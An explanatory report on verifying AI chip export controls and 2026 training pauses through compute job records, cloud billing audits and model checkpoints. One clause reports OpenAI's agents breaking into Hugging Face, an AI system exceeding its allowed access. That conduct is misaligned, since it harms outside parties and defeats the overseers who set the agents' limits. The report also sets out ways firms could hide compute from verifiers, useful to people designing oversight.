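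The new rule is mainly about who uses a data centre remotely. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That many chips would provide 6.6 million chip-hours in a year, slightly less than the 7.0 million needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

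Allocation records would be good evidence of whether a data centre was within this limit, because the limit applies to the capacity customers can use, however busy the chips are. But the records BIS expects exporters to obtain are about who owns or controls the data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep evidence of the data centre's checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

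Companies may consult their job records anyway to see how they allocate computing capacity. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) advises them to review both this and who owns their customers.

The rule also exempts capacity used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. According to Holland & Knight, the operator has to submit a report to claim this exemption. A customer training a language model would therefore have a reason to call its work a recommender system, and a job name would not show whether that was true.

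### A proposed audit of cloud customers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a more direct use of job records, called a compute provisioning audit. Its purpose is to check limits on how much computation a cloud company may sell to particular customers. The cloud company would carry out every step:

1. Collect the cluster's allocation logs and its billing or usage records, and link them to each customer. Include telemetry where it exists.
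2. Convert each customer's use into FLOP, as in the first of the EU's two methods.
3. Add up all of the customer's jobs and check the total against the chip-hours on its bills.
4. Report each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

If the cloud company can't measure utilisation, it can use a standard assumption or estimate it from power use, though either could be far off.

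A customer could divide its work among several cloud companies and stay below the limit at each. The proposal therefore calls for the companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Otherwise, five companies could each truthfully report 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a customer that had used 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

The proposal rates this audit as "novel", because nobody yet uses it to verify export controls, and its effectiveness as "medium", meaning that it offers meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. Its two authors based these ratings on their own judgement and did not test the audit. They acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify the documents. The government has not yet set up a system for accrediting auditors.

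Checking the logs against the bills could catch a job that the cloud company charged for but left out of its report, though not work that nobody paid for, such as a model the company trained for itself. To catch that work, the auditor would also have to account for the whole cluster's compute. The chip counts in the abandoned 2025 rules would have helped with that accounting.

The proposal predates the November 2026 rule, and at the time US export controls didn't directly regulate cloud access. An audit for the new limit could be simpler, because it would only need to establish how many chips of each type the restricted customers could use at once. The cloud company could skip the conversion to FLOP, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

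### Reporting on a customer or on oneself

A cloud company is usually a better source of records than the developer that rents from it. The developer may be able to delete a job's record if it administers Slurm on its rented cluster, but it can't delete the cloud company's record of which nodes it rented. The cloud company also wants to charge for every hour, so it has a financial reason to keep complete records.

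| Who reports | Who can change the records | Who gains from an omission | What could contradict the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, about a customer | The cloud company | The customer, and the cloud company if it would otherwise lose the sale | The customer's own records and payments |
| Laboratory, about a cluster it rents | The laboratory, if it administers the scheduler | The laboratory | The cloud company's records |
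| Laboratory, about a cluster it owns | The laboratory | The laboratory | Chip sales, electricity use and other outside evidence |

The cloud company's incentives change if it would lose a large customer or a supply of chips by reporting accurately. It might then help the customer hide the work, and it has the access to do so. Some cloud companies also train their own models, and when they do, they are in the same position as a laboratory with its own data centre.

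In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The case suggests how far a supplier might go to deceive inspectors. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the alleged scheme used dummies with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to stand in for the missing servers during inspections, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only counted labels could have confirmed a false inventory, and the dummies might have looked like idle nodes in a job log.

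Even an honest cloud company knows more about how much hardware its customers used than about what they did with it. Ansari lists the information such companies already collect, including chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use. A company can use this information to give a warning when a customer approaches a threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. But this information does not cover computers that a developer owns, so a large laboratory with its own data centres could do all its training without creating any such records at another company.

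### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they had paused some of their training. Job records are an obvious way to support such a claim, because it means that work of a certain kind did not run between two dates.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations.

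Because some training continued, a verifier testing this claim would have needed job records that showed which model each job trained and by what method, not just whether the accelerators were busy. Those records still couldn't show whether OpenAI intended to deploy a model, so OpenAI would have needed to list the affected models when the pause began.

The short period would make compute accounting easier for large runs. On the 100,000-chip H100 cluster, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 21% of the chip-hours in two weeks, compared with 3.3% of those in 90 days. But OpenAI's pause had no minimum run size, so even a small amount of reinforcement learning on one of the listed models would have broken it. The unexplained hours on any real cluster would be enough for that.

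OpenAI also paused some inference in its research clusters, where models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Job records would be more useful here, because a verifier could compare each job's start time with its approval date and ask about any that started before approval.

Anthropic's pause concerned pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Hindustan Times (2026), drawing on a Reuters report about the company's stock-market filing, says Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. A large pre-training run normally occupies many accelerators for weeks, so it would be harder to overlook in a complete log than a small reinforcement learning job.

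If the run had already started, the saved copies of the model could provide another check. Anthropic could have given a verifier the hash of the latest copy when the pause began. When training resumed, the verifier could re-run the first stretch from that copy and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. A match would be good evidence that the main run had continued from where it stopped, though Anthropic could have trained a second copy elsewhere during the pause.

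Both companies had reasons to resume early. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. But Anthropic also had a strong legal reason to describe its pause accurately in a filing to investors. In both cases, perhaps the more likely problem was a team that ignored or misunderstood the order to pause. Job records would be quite good evidence of that for the company's own managers, who would want the log to be accurate.

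The public accounts don't show whether anyone outside the companies saw such records. Neither Help Net Security nor Hindustan Times mentions an outside check of the job logs, and both rely on what the companies disclosed.
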